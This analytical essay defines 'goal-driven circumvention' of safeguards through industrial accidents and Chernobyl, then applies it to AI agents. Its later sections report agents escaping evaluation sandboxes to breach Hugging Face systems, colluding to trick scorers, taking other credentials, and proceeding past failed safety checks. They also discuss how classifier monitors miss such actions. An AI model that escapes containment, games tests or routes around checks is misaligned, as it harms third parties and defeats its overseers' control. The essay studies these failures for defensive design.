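# Goal-driven circumvention of safeguards: between accident and adversary

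## Accidents, adversaries and the safeguards built for each

Goal-driven circumvention means knowingly getting round a safeguard to finish an assigned task, without wanting the harm the safeguard is there to prevent. A safeguard can be a device, a rule, a barrier or a check. People who run dangerous machines have long got round safeguards in this way. In 2026, what looks like much the same behaviour appeared in AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a web browser to work toward a goal over many steps. The subject falls awkwardly between safety engineering, which deals mainly with accidents, and security engineering, which deals mainly with attacks.

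A supervisor at a fish factory in Lerwick, Shetland, nearly died in such a case on 10 October 2024. A blockage had stopped a palletiser, a machine that stacks goods on pallets, inside a fenced area. The proper way in was through a gate with an interlock, a safety device that cut the machine's power when the gate opened. But a forklift truck had hit the gate earlier that year and left it hard to open, so the supervisor went in through a damaged part of the fence, with the power still on. He set off a sensor as he walked along the conveyor, and the machine restarted. Its pushers struck him repeatedly until a colleague hit the emergency stop. He suffered eight broken ribs, two collapsed lungs and a pelvis broken in five places. This account comes from *Six-figure fine for fish processing company after supervisor suffered life-threatening injuries*, which Britain's workplace safety regulator,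 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published after the company pleaded guilty and a court ordered it to pay £451,500.

A part had broken and the man trod on the sensor by accident, but he went round the gate deliberately. According to Shetland News' *Fish processing firm fined after worker suffers life-threatening injuries* (2026), another senior member of staff had shown him the way in, and both men used it to clear frequent blockages. The company told the court that it had not known about this, and that its stated practice was to stop the machine and report the blockage to a supervisor. The injured man was himself a supervisor. Nothing in either account suggests that he wished anyone harm. He wanted the line running again, and he was the one who got hurt. The HSE inspector spoke of a safety control that had failed, as one might describe a mechanical fault, but also of what "a determined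 employee" could do to the fence, which is closer to how one might describe an adversary.

Injuries often happen during jams. *The Machine Operator's Jammed-Feedstock-Clearing Task* (2001) cites an earlier finding by Backstrom and Doos that a disturbance in the flow of material, such as a stuck piece, preceded about 25% of injuries involving automated machinery. That figure covers all such injuries, including those in which every safeguard was in place.

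### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Safety engineers mostly plan for accidents and other chance events. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2010, lists the events that nuclear safety assessments consider: earthquakes and floods, hardware failures, fires, loss of power, and human mistakes such as applying a procedure incorrectly. None of these events is a deliberate attempt to exploit a weakness.

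With enough records of past accidents, engineers can estimate how often each kind of failure will occur. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) observes that such estimates typically work well for accidents, because accidental risks stay fairly stable once identified, although a rare surprise can still get through. When the estimated risk is too high, engineers usually add another layer of protection. Nuclear plants call this defence in depth, and the IAEA describes the layers in order: preventing faults, detecting them early if prevention fails, limiting the damage, and having an emergency plan in case all of that fails. Layers protect best when they fail independently, because harm then requires several unrelated failures at the same time.

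The odds of an accidental failure do not predict how often an intelligent opponent can cause it. According to Qi and colleagues, a failure that would happen by chance one time in a million may be one an attacker can cause every time. Security engineers therefore prefer to assume the worst case and judge a system by its weakest point rather than its average failure rate.

The best-known statement of the contrast between accidents and adversaries comes from two Cambridge computer security researchers, Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's Computer*. They studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers on a network establish each other's identity. A typical protocol has only two to five messages, but it is hard to get right because an opponent can alter messages at will. Researchers kept finding errors in famous protocols years after publication, twelve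 years in one case and seventeen in another that Needham had helped to design. Anderson and Needham compare writing a protocol for such a network to programming "Satan's computer", a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Murphy's computer, named after the adage that whatever can go wrong will, is the ordinary kind. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001), describes programming it as making a program work despite random errors and mistakes.

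In one of Anderson and Needham's examples, a large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the customer's cash card. The encryption was not broken, but the bank had not linked the PIN to the account number, and criminals discovered the omission. Random damage to a card would hardly ever have caused a withdrawal from someone else's account, but a thief had to find the flaw only once, and the one who did taught others to use it.

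Even individual tools can be built for accidents or for adversaries. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with two ways of checking that a message has arrived intact. In the first, the sender uses a formula to calculate a short number from the message, called a checksum, and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. This works as designed against noise on the line, which is very unlikely to alter a message and leave it with a matching checksum. But a forger can alter the message and calculate a new checksum for it. To stop the forger, the sender needs a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key that only the sender and receiver hold, so the forger can't calculate a valid code for the altered message.

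Anderson and Needham used the devil as a planning assumption and did not think real attackers were that diabolical. Surveys of banking systems and utility meters had shown that most security failures happened because opportunists took advantage of blunders in design and management. Attackers seldom attacked the cryptography directly. The supervisor in the Lerwick case was also an opportunist who used damage that somebody else had left unrepaired.

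### Two professions and a gap between them

Preventing accidents and defending against adversaries became the work of separate professions, safety and security. *Safety and Security*, a book chapter on attempts to bring the two together, describes them as fields that developed differently, on quite separate scientific and technical foundations. Qi and colleagues note that in nuclear power, governments even handled safety and security separately in negotiations and treaties. The separation carried over into AI research, where a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing those systems against adversaries.

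Safety and security engineering have moved closer together. Safety engineering traditionally leaves out malevolent behaviour, according to Paul (2015) in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, forced a change. Some physical structures also affect both safety and security. A reactor's containment building, the IAEA points out, keeps radioactive material in after an accident and keeps attackers out, while a barrier that delays intruders can also delay staff escaping a fire. Most of the work connecting the two fields, though, concerns attacks that cause accidents, or measures against one that interfere with measures against the other. It offers less guidance on employees who mean well but still bypass a safeguard.

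The IAEA describes safety as dealing with unintended events, and security as dealing with deliberate acts by people who intend both to steal or cause damage and to circumvent protective measures. The Lerwick supervisor's case fits neither description fully. He meant to circumvent the gate but not to steal or damage anything, and although his injury was unintended, the act that exposed him to it was deliberate.

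Other authors' categories do cover the worker. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes a way to separate safety from security in Chinese, where the word *anquan* covers both. It lists "foreseeable misuse" among the sources of safety risk and "insiders" among the sources of security risk, so he could fall under either. Lin and colleagues sort by intent to harm, which makes the worker a safety problem. They classify AI systems with misaligned objectives, meaning objectives that differ from what people wanted, in the same way.

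This seems right as a matter of blame, but it is a risky guide to design because designers tend to choose their tools according to the label. Lin and colleagues' own example of a safety tool is the checksum, which works only because noise cannot recompute it. The gate and fence were likewise designed on the assumption that nobody would study them, but the supervisor knew exactly what the gate did and where the fence was weak. Qi and colleagues concede that there is a grey area between adversarial and non-adversarial situations, but their example is of casual users who give a chatbot provocative input out of curiosity or for fun. Those users are outsiders with little at stake, whereas a worker inside a plant has legitimate access and a job to finish.

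The two kinds of failure can combine. In January 2023 a press operator at a Kentucky brake-parts factory defeated the interlock on the machine's access door so that he could set up the press with the door open. A metal pin inside the press shattered and a fragment killed him. *Press Operator Killed by Ejected Fragment* (Kentucky FACE Program, 2025) records that the factory had rules against bypassing interlocks, training on those rules and a disciplinary system to enforce them. The pin's failure fits the random model well enough; the managers could not explain afterwards exactly how it broke. The open door does not fit that model, because the operator defeated the interlock on purpose, and a closed door might have stopped the fragment.

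Afterwards the employer moved the interlock switch several feet higher and changed the wiring so that the press would stay off with the door open even if someone interfered with the switch. The employer had begun to design against deliberate interference by its own employees, since raising a switch makes it harder to reach but no less likely to fail at random.

In December 2005, a worker at an Oregon wood mill was clearing a jam in a running wood chipper when it threw out a chunk of wood and killed him. The manufacturer had fitted an interlock that shut the chipper down when anyone raised its hood. According to the Oregon FACE Program's *Mill worker killed by flying chunk of wood from chipper* (2007), a switch had been added to override the interlock because clearing jams with the chipper running saved time, and workers reportedly learned to use the switch in training. Supervisors had helped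 with the job themselves. The physical act closely resembles the one in Kentucky, but the Kentucky operator was breaking his employer's rules, while the Oregon worker was following his employer's instructions. A useful definition of the class has to account for that difference.

### Agents, sandboxes and capability evaluations

Software can now produce similar cases. A language model on its own turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools and gives it a goal. OpenAI explained in an August 2026 technical report that it gave agents in its research environment a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages.

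An agent with such tools can do real damage, so developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. OpenAI intended some workloads to run with no internet or tool access, but others had to read web pages or install packages, so it gave those centrally controlled channels to the outside. Like the gate in Lerwick, these openings existed because people needed the work inside to get done.

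One use of a sandbox is to run capability evaluations, which test the most that a model can do. ExploitGym, for example, measures whether a model can discover and exploit security flaws in software. An automated program called the scorer checks whether the agent has completed each task. It tests only what its designers built it to test, so an agent may be able to earn a good score in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Some tasks also turn out to be impossible to pass by any permitted method, usually because of a mistake in their design.

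OpenAI normally surrounds its public models with classifiers, programs that detect and block high-risk cyber activity. It ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, without them to estimate the model's full ability and decide what safeguards a release would need. With the classifiers on, a low score could mean either that the model lacked the ability or that the classifiers had blocked its attempts, and the two cases call for very different precautions. The reasoning is sound, but without the classifiers, containment during the test depended more on the sandbox.

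During evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the intrusion as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. Outside investigators reached a compatible view of the motive. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a summary of work by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, describes agents in separate sandboxes coordinating for days on ways to trick the scorer. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) reports that much of that effort went into passing "impossible" challenges.

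These agents resemble the supervisor in the Lerwick case in that they had an assigned task, met a barrier and showed no evident wish for the harm that followed. The resemblance could mislead, because the supervisor knew what a fence was for and risked his own body in going round it, and neither point can be applied to a language model without argument. It is therefore an open question whether such agents belong with him in a class of failure between accident and attack. A second question, which developers need answered fairly soon, is which controls fail against such behaviour and which still hold. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent another incident.

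## What counts as goal-driven circumvention

When the Lerwick supervisor went round the gate, he committed what safety researchers call a violation. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, did much to establish the term in *Human Error* (1990), which sorts unsafe acts into errors, violations and sabotage. Errors are unintended, as when a person presses the wrong button, forgets a step, or does the wrong thing believing it to be right. Violations are deliberate departures from the practices that designers, managers or regulators consider necessary for safe operation, though Reason added that they are "not necessarily reprehensible". If the person also wants to cause damage, the act is sabotage.

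Regulators draw a similar distinction. HSE guidance describes violations as usually well-meaning, rarely malicious, and generally the result of wanting to get the job done as efficiently as possible. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, reasons in its *Human factors* guidance that a saboteur achieves exactly the damage intended, so sabotage is not human error and calls for discipline. It counts an ordinary violation as human error only when the violation fails to achieve what the person wanted or has bad consequences that nobody anticipated. The label therefore depends on luck, since the same walk through the damaged fence would be human error on the day the palletiser restarted but not on the days it stayed still.

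Reason's interest in violations began with Chernobyl, where operators deliberately departed from safe procedures shortly before the reactor exploded. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he attributed a significant number of accidents to operators who disable defences, knowingly or not, to pursue goals that seem "sensible or necessary" at the time.

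He distinguished routine violations from exceptional ones. The chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, in his later book *The Human Contribution*, compares routine violations to the muddy tracks that walkers wear across a park's grass when the proper path is longer. People take these shortcuts out of habit, in places where nobody much punishes violations or rewards compliance. Exceptional violations happen in rare or unfamiliar situations. In the chapter's example, one of two people inspecting an oil pipeline jumps into the inspection pit and collapses in poisonous gas. The other jumps in after him, despite being trained to stay out and radio for help.

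The chapter also describes situational violations, which people commit because they cannot do the job within the rules. British Rail forbade shunters, the workers who joined wagons together, to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them towards each other. But some couplings were so short that they could be connected only at the moment of contact, when the buffers were squeezed tight. To join those wagons straight away, a shunter had to be standing between them. Shunters died between the buffers every year in British Rail's last days. According to Reason, safety rules accumulate after accidents, each one prohibiting something that went wrong before, until they no longer permit everything the job requires.

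Situational violations come closest to goal-driven circumvention, but violations as a whole are too broad a class. Reason includes drivers who speed for the joy of it and sailors who pass close to another ship to relieve boredom, and neither needs to break a rule to finish the journey. *Bending the rules* (2016) also counts unintentional breaches. Yet the class is too narrow to include the Oregon mill worker, who broke no workplace rule when he overrode the interlock.

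Computer security researchers make a similar division between employees' mistakes, deliberate rule-breaking without malice, and malicious abuse. Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace*, observed that employees often knowingly use computer systems insecurely and break security policies without meaning any harm. Few studies had examined why, so they built a model and tested it with a workplace survey. Willison and Warkentin (2013), in *Beyond deterrence*, called for more research on employees who maliciously abuse their employers' systems. They attributed non-malicious noncompliance to poor training, low motivation, weak commitment and oversight. Those causes cover employees who don't know the rule or don't much care about it, but not an employee who knows the rule, cares about security and breaks it anyway because a report is due.

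### Four conditions

An act is goal-driven circumvention when four things are true of it:

1. A restriction stands between the actor and an assigned task.
2. The actor knows of the restriction.
3. The actor gets round it as a means of finishing the task.
4. The actor does not want the harm that the restriction guards against.

The Lerwick supervisor and the Kentucky press operator who defeated the interlock on his machine's door both meet all four conditions. The Oregon worker probably does too, because the conditions concern the safeguard and not his employer's opinion of it. His employer's approval does bear on whether to discipline him. That would have achieved little, because whoever added the override switch had already got round the interlock for everyone who later used it. Approval can also mean that an act isn't circumvention. A manager who has the authority to remove a safeguard,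 weighs the danger and puts another protection in its place has changed the system rather than got round it.

Suppose a new worker reaches over a low barrier to free a stuck box, and nobody has told him that the rule is to stop the conveyor first. This is an error rather than a violation. HSE warns that investigators often mistake failures of this kind, which come from poor training, for violations. The distinction is easier to draw with devices than with rules, because a worker can see a locked gate but may not have read the page in the manual. A worker can also knowingly get round a safeguard without understanding the danger behind it, as when he sees a locked gate and climbs over it with no idea what the machine inside can do.

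A nurse is treating a patient in severe allergic shock. The adrenaline is in a cabinet that will not open until a pharmacist approves the order, and no pharmacist is answering, so she forces the lock. If the cabinet had an emergency release, using it would be permitted and would not count as circumvention. Without one, she meets all four conditions for goal-driven circumvention, and she was right to do it. Reason's chapter calls this a "correct violation" and takes its example from the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Emergency procedures sent the crew to the accommodation block, which was in the path of the fireball, and most of those who complied died. The survivors included divers who ignored the instructions and climbed down towards the sea. Classifying an act as goal-driven circumvention therefore doesn't settle whether it was wrong. Designers still need to know about cases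 like the nurse's, because a lock is badly designed if good staff have to break it.

A saboteur who wants to ruin a press might defeat the same door interlock as the Kentucky operator and, when caught, say he was behind schedule. He fails the fourth condition because he wants the damage, but an observer may not be able to tell that from a single incident. The act looks the same, and his explanation is poor evidence because an honest worker would give the same one.

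A person might tell an AI agent to publish a report by noon, but also to publish nothing until a colleague has approved it. The colleague is away. If the agent thinks the deadline replaced the approval rule, it has misunderstood its instructions, which is an error. If it believes the rule still applies and enters the approval itself, it has circumvented a restriction to finish its task. Reason uses the phrase "double bind" for operators whose task makes violations inevitable. Much of the fault in this case lies with the person who gave the instructions, but the agent could have asked which instruction took priority.

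The fourth condition is the hardest to apply when the actor needs what the safeguard protects. For example, a fitter whose wrench breaks during a repair might force open another crew's locked toolbox and take theirs. The lock is there to stop people taking tools, and he means to take one. But he does not want the other crew to go without, and he would have left the box alone if his own wrench had not broken. It seems best to say that an actor wants the harm only if he wants it for its own sake or because the task consists of causing it. On that reading, the fitter belongs in the class, while a burglar hired to steal the wrench does not. Cases like the fitter's are likely to be common among AI agents, which may need somebody else's password or data to finish a job.

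None of the four conditions involves concealment. A worker may hide from his supervisor that he bypassed a safeguard because he fears losing his job, and a saboteur may act openly. Hiding an act makes it harder to stop and can be evidence about motive, but it does not by itself show that the actor wanted harm.

### Degrees of fault

Criminal law also has to separate people who want to cause harm from people who risk causing it. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, has four grades of fault. A person acts purposely if the result is their aim, and knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have noticed such a risk but did not.

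The Code applies these grades separately to each element of an offence, and the same approach works for circumvention. The actor gets round the safeguard purposely, but is typically reckless or negligent about the harm, depending on whether the danger crossed their mind. Terms such as "accident" and "attack" do not fit because each implies a single state of mind for the whole event. The nurse is not reckless, because the risk she took was justified.

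The class also includes some people whom a court would treat severely. A plant manager who disconnects a faulty smoke filter to meet an order, certain that the fumes will reach the houses next door, does not want to poison anyone. He meets the four conditions, but he has caused the harm knowingly, and few people would think him much better than someone who wanted it. He therefore belongs near the saboteur when we assign blame. But repairing the filter would remove his reason for disconnecting it, so he resembles the Lerwick supervisor when we choose controls.

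### Can software know or want anything?

Two of the conditions refer to what the actor knows and wants, and software probably does neither in the way a person does. Nobody has settled whether language models have beliefs or desires. But the definition still works if "knows" and "wants" refer to patterns of behaviour that an experimenter can check.

To test whether an agent knows about a restriction, an experimenter can run the task with and without it. If the agent tries the permitted route, is refused, and only then looks for another way, the refusal evidently affected what it did. An agent that has read nothing about the restriction and takes the same path whether or not it is there is more like a worker who was never told the rule.

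An experimenter can test an agent's purpose in several ways. One is to cancel the task. An agent that was getting round a restriction only to finish its work then has no further use for the breach, but one that wanted the access or the damage still has a reason to continue. Another is to open a permitted route, for example by granting the access the agent lacked or repairing a task that was impossible to complete. A third is to offer two equally quick routes, only one of which does damage, and see whether the agent prefers the damaging one. The saboteur at the press would have a reason to choose it, and the Kentucky operator would not.

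These tests work better on software than on people. An experimenter can run an agent hundreds of times from the same starting point, changing one detail at a time, but can't return the Lerwick supervisor to the same situation with the gate repaired to see whether he would use it.

The results still need careful interpretation. According to Reason's chapter, people who first break a rule because they have to often find the new way easier and make a habit of it. An agent could likewise keep using a bypass after a permitted route opens because training has made the bypass its usual method. This would not show that it wants to cause harm. Withdrawing the task should help distinguish the two, since a habit of working in a certain way gives an agent no reason to act when there is no work. But if training has taught an agent to aim for a high score, cancelling the user's request while the scorer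 is still running may leave its goal in place. An agent could also stop only because it recognised the test, which is a problem for any method of judging motive from behaviour.

Developers already have a practical reason to judge agents by what they do and not by how they explain it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a classifier that decides whether to allow riskier actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so that the user does not have to approve each one. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary because the agent might produce a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly agreed.

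Auto mode also comes close to running one of the tests during ordinary work. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to route around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and hands over to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the system as blocking risky actions "while Claude looks for another route". That route could be a permitted alternative or a second attempt at the blocked action. A developer who counted how often each happened over many sessions would learn a good deal about how an agent treats restrictions.

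### Existing categories of AI failure

Goal-driven circumvention needs its own class only if the existing classes leave something out. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the severe risks from highly capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on technical defences against the first two. An agent might finish its user's task with a password it knows to be off limits. Misuse is a poor fit for this case, because DeepMind's measures against misuse aim to keep dangerous abilities away from "threat actors", and this user only wanted the work done. The agent knew about the restriction, so this was not a mistake in the ordinary sense either. Structural risks might explain why the developer released the agent too early, but not what the agent did.

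That leaves misalignment, and DeepMind's defences against it seem relevant. They begin with training and oversight intended to produce a well-aligned model, and add monitoring and access control to limit the harm if that fails. But misalignment would also cover scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to comply, and scheming calls for a different response from borrowing a password to finish a task. Granting proper access or repairing an impossible task removes the password borrower's reason to get round the restriction, but does nothing about hidden aims. A scheming agent would also have a standing reason to weaken the monitoring, whereas an agent trying only to finish its task would have one only when the monitoring got in its way.

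In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo summarised misuse as humans using AIs to do bad things, and misalignment as AIs autonomously deciding to do bad things. Neither summary naturally describes the password case, in which a human asked for something harmless and the agent tried to provide it.

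Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that both terms mislead people about how AI might cause a catastrophe. "Accident" suggests something unpredictable, but the danger may be painfully obvious to developers who do not take it seriously enough. Krueger later added in a comment that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so "misuse" is misleading in suggesting that somebody set out to do evil; many people, though, will accept some risk to others for a large personal benefit. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from reckless or negligent deployment, encouraged by incentives.

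Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents, such as a driver who closes their eyes on a dare and "accidentally" hits a shop. Byrnes wanted to keep the word for any bad outcome in which an AI system does something its designers never wanted, however careless they had been. Seb Farquhar read Krueger as describing negligent but unintended events, and placed these between accident and misuse.

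Krueger's argument is about the people who build and release AI systems, and an agent's conduct is a separate matter from its developer's. Farquhar's middle ground therefore does not fit goal-driven circumvention, although it seems to. In Byrnes's usage, an agent that deliberately gets round a restriction has caused an accident, because its designers did not want it to. Krueger is right that "accident" can make a foreseeable failure sound like bad luck. The remedy is to say whose intention the word refers to. A middle category for negligent developers would leave the agent's intention unspecified.

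The closest existing category is the overeager agent in Anthropic's account of auto mode. Such an agent understands what the user wants and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic says this behaviour is hard to catch because it involves no hostile reasoning and looks like sensible problem-solving. The account gives three other reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it may make an honest mistake, follow malicious instructions planted in a file or web page, or be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic reported no misalignment of that kind in practice. Under DeepMind's categories, an overeager agent would probably count as misaligned, so the two companies could describe the same incident quite differently.

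Some of Anthropic's examples would count as goal-driven circumvention. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and searched for other credentials without asking. Another tried to go ahead with a software release after a safety check had failed. Other examples would not count. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, it also began deleting copies on a shared server. The agent went too far, but it didn't get around any restriction. Anthropic attributes a similar deletion in its log to a misinterpreted instruction and still calls it overeager, so the line between overeagerness and honest mistakes is not firm.

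Overeagerness also depends on what the user would approve, and users can approve things they have no authority to approve. If an employee tells an agent to skip the company's security review and the agent obeys, it circumvents the company's safeguard without exceeding the user's wishes.

Even so, Anthropic's category covers behavior that other classifications leave out. Commenting on auto mode in August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison named two safety problems with agents: accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files, and planted instructions. With only those two categories, an agent that knowingly skips a failed check would have to be classed under accidental damage.

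Anthropic's own tests suggest that judging where permission ends is harder than recognising danger. The classifier let through 17% of 52 overeager actions collected from employees' real sessions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of a system. The comparison is loose, because the first set is small and real while the second is large and synthetic. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger and then treated something the user had said earlier as permission for the action.

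## Chernobyl and a chemical plant: two cases of disabled safeguards

In 1990, Reason cited Chernobyl as a case of operators disabling their own defences. The standard account of the accident at the time came largely from Soviet officials, and in 1992 the international experts who had endorsed that account withdrew a good part of it. Chernobyl therefore needs checking before it can support any argument about goal-driven circumvention. A 2008 explosion at a West Virginia pesticide plant is less famous but fits the definition better.

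The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the IAEA, wrote the two main international reports on Chernobyl. The first, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), is usually called INSAG-1. The group wrote it in a week, after Soviet scientists had presented their findings in Vienna. The second, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, reprints two later Soviet investigations, one of them by a commission under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had moved to the state nuclear regulator.

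### The night of 25–26 April 1986

The test that ended in the explosion was meant to check a safety feature. If the plant lost its electricity supply, the emergency diesel generators would take a short time to start. The designers wanted the turbine, still spinning after its steam was cut off, to power the cooling pumps until they started. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without this test. Engineers had tried it on Unit 3 in 1982, but the turbine did not supply power for long enough. They ran further tests in 1984 and 1985.

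Operators began reducing the reactor's power just after 1 a.m. on 25 April, and it was down to half within three hours. At 2 p.m. they isolated the emergency core cooling system, which supplies water if the normal cooling circuit breaks, as the test programme required. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked for a delay, and the reactor ran at about half power until 11.10 p.m. with its emergency cooling still disconnected.

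At 12.28 a.m., while operators were switching from one automatic control system to another, the power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30 or less. A reactor that has just lost power builds up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and so suppresses the chain reaction. To compensate, the operators withdrew control rods, which also absorb neutrons. By about 1 a.m. they had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts. The test programme specified 700, but they could not reach that level and went ahead with the test anyway.

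Withdrawing the rods reduced the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the absorption left inside the reactor, measured in control rods. The operating procedures required an immediate shutdown if the margin fell to 15 rods. A calculation made after the accident put it at 8 rods just before the test.

The staff also changed some of the automatic protections. At 12.36 they lowered the steam pressure at which the turbine would stop. At 12.43 they blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped.

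The test began at 1:23:04 a.m., when operators closed the steam valves to the turbine. The reactor behaved as expected for the next half-minute. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods down into the core. Alarms for a rapid rise in power went off three seconds later, and six seconds after that another alarm indicated that a fuel channel had burst.

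The shutdown rods had a dangerous flaw. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, a column of water sat beneath the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so as the rod started down and the graphite pushed the water out, the reaction at the bottom of the core increased for a few seconds. Nearly all the rods were starting from the top, so the effect was large. The extra heat turned cooling water into steam, and in this type of reactor, under those conditions, the steam raised the power further.

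Steinberg's commission concluded that pressing the button started the accident. INSAG was more cautious, calling the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button, but Steinberg later told NEI Magazine that the test was over and the shift supervisor had ordered a shutdown.

### Which rules did the operators break?

The findings in INSAG-7 and the commission's report can be set out act by act:

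| What the staff did | Did a rule in force forbid it? | Did it contribute to the explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated the emergency core cooling | Disputed. The chief engineer could authorise it and did, but the commission still counted it as a breach | No |
| Let the rod margin fall below 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked the shutdown signal for the loss of both turbines | No. Procedures required this at low power | No |
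| Left a low-water shutdown on the wrong setting | Yes | No |
| Lowered the steam pressure at which the turbine would stop | No | No |
| Ran the test at 200 megawatts | No operating rule did, but the test programme specified 700 | Probably |
| Ran all eight main cooling pumps | No, but the flow through some of them broke a limit | Unclear |

Blocking the turbine signal looked especially damning in 1986, when INSAG-1 stated that the signal would have saved the reactor. But the signal would have sent the same rods into the same core, and INSAG accepted in 1992 that this might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier.

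INSAG-1 also stated that normal procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. The group had relied on conversations with Soviet experts, and no such rule existed. After certain faults on the electricity grid, the procedures even required operators to reduce the reactor's power to between 200 and 300 megawatts, with no limit on how long it could stay there. The commission calculated that the rod margin could then fall below 15 in about an hour without any action by the staff. The procedures required a shutdown at that point, which could have caused a similar explosion.

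The low-water setting was a real breach, but it may not have been deliberate. The designers had left operators to change this setting by hand as the power changed, because an automatic change would have caused unwanted shutdowns. The staff did not change it while struggling with the fall in power, and they may have forgotten to. The logs contain no record of it. A second protection against low water remained active throughout.

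Running below the minimum rod margin was the one clear breach that mattered. The margin had also been below the limit from about 7 a.m. to 1.30 p.m. on 25 April, when the procedures required a shutdown, but this earlier breach played no part in the accident. The commission assumed that the staff had broken the rule deliberately that time, although they knew that the computer's figure was unreliable because it left out 12 rods.

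What they knew during the night is less certain. The computer that calculated the margin stood about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, and became unreliable during the test. INSAG thought the operator probably did not know the figure but did know the margin was shrinking. The staff also wrongly thought the limit was for keeping the power evenly spread through the core. Nobody had told them that it determined whether an emergency shutdown would work.

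Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the rod effect in 1983. The chief design organisation told the other plants about it and announced a limit on the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely, but the limit never took effect.

### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

INSAG-1 described the operators as withdrawing rods and switching off safety systems "deliberately and in violation of rules". It also criticised the reactor's design, including its tendency to gain power as steam formed, but the group did not yet know about the flaw in the rods. By 1992 the group had shifted its emphasis to the rods, the safety systems and the information the operators had lacked. But it still called some of the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", and its harshest criticism was of the decision to change the test plan on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned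 for.

Some Soviet scientists had understood the problem much earlier. In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, examined 13 possible explanations, including sabotage with an explosive device, and found that only the rod effect agreed with the recorded data. Steinberg told NEI Magazine that the same institute then prepared the Soviet report for Vienna, which blamed the staff, and that he still did not understand why.

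Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought even INSAG-7 was wrong. In a published reply, he asked how, and why, operators should have compensated for design errors they did not know about. He had a personal stake in the answer, since a Soviet court had sent him to prison for his part in the accident.

The evidence supports him on the design. Steinberg's commission agreed that the staff had every right to expect the shutdown system to work. Steinberg had run part of the plant himself and might have sympathised with its operators, but the other Soviet report in INSAG-7 also lists the rod effect among the reactor's defects. The heads of the reactor's design bureau and of the Kurchatov Institute, who had the opposite interest, signed that report. It is also unclear whether obeying the 15-rod rule late in the night would have helped, because the commission suspected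 that by 12.30 a.m. any emergency shutdown would already have damaged the core.

Dyatlov's question has less force when applied to the conduct of the test. Operators can obey a limit without knowing the reason for it, and this one was in writing. INSAG added that the rods were so far out that they would have compromised an emergency shutdown even if their design had been sound. The commission partly defended the operators on this point by noting that other Soviet reactors allowed full withdrawal. But the hidden flaw does not explain why the staff, having failed to reach 700 megawatts, carried on at 200 without asking anyone to assess the change. They could see that the reactor was not in the state the plan called for, even without knowing about the graphite.

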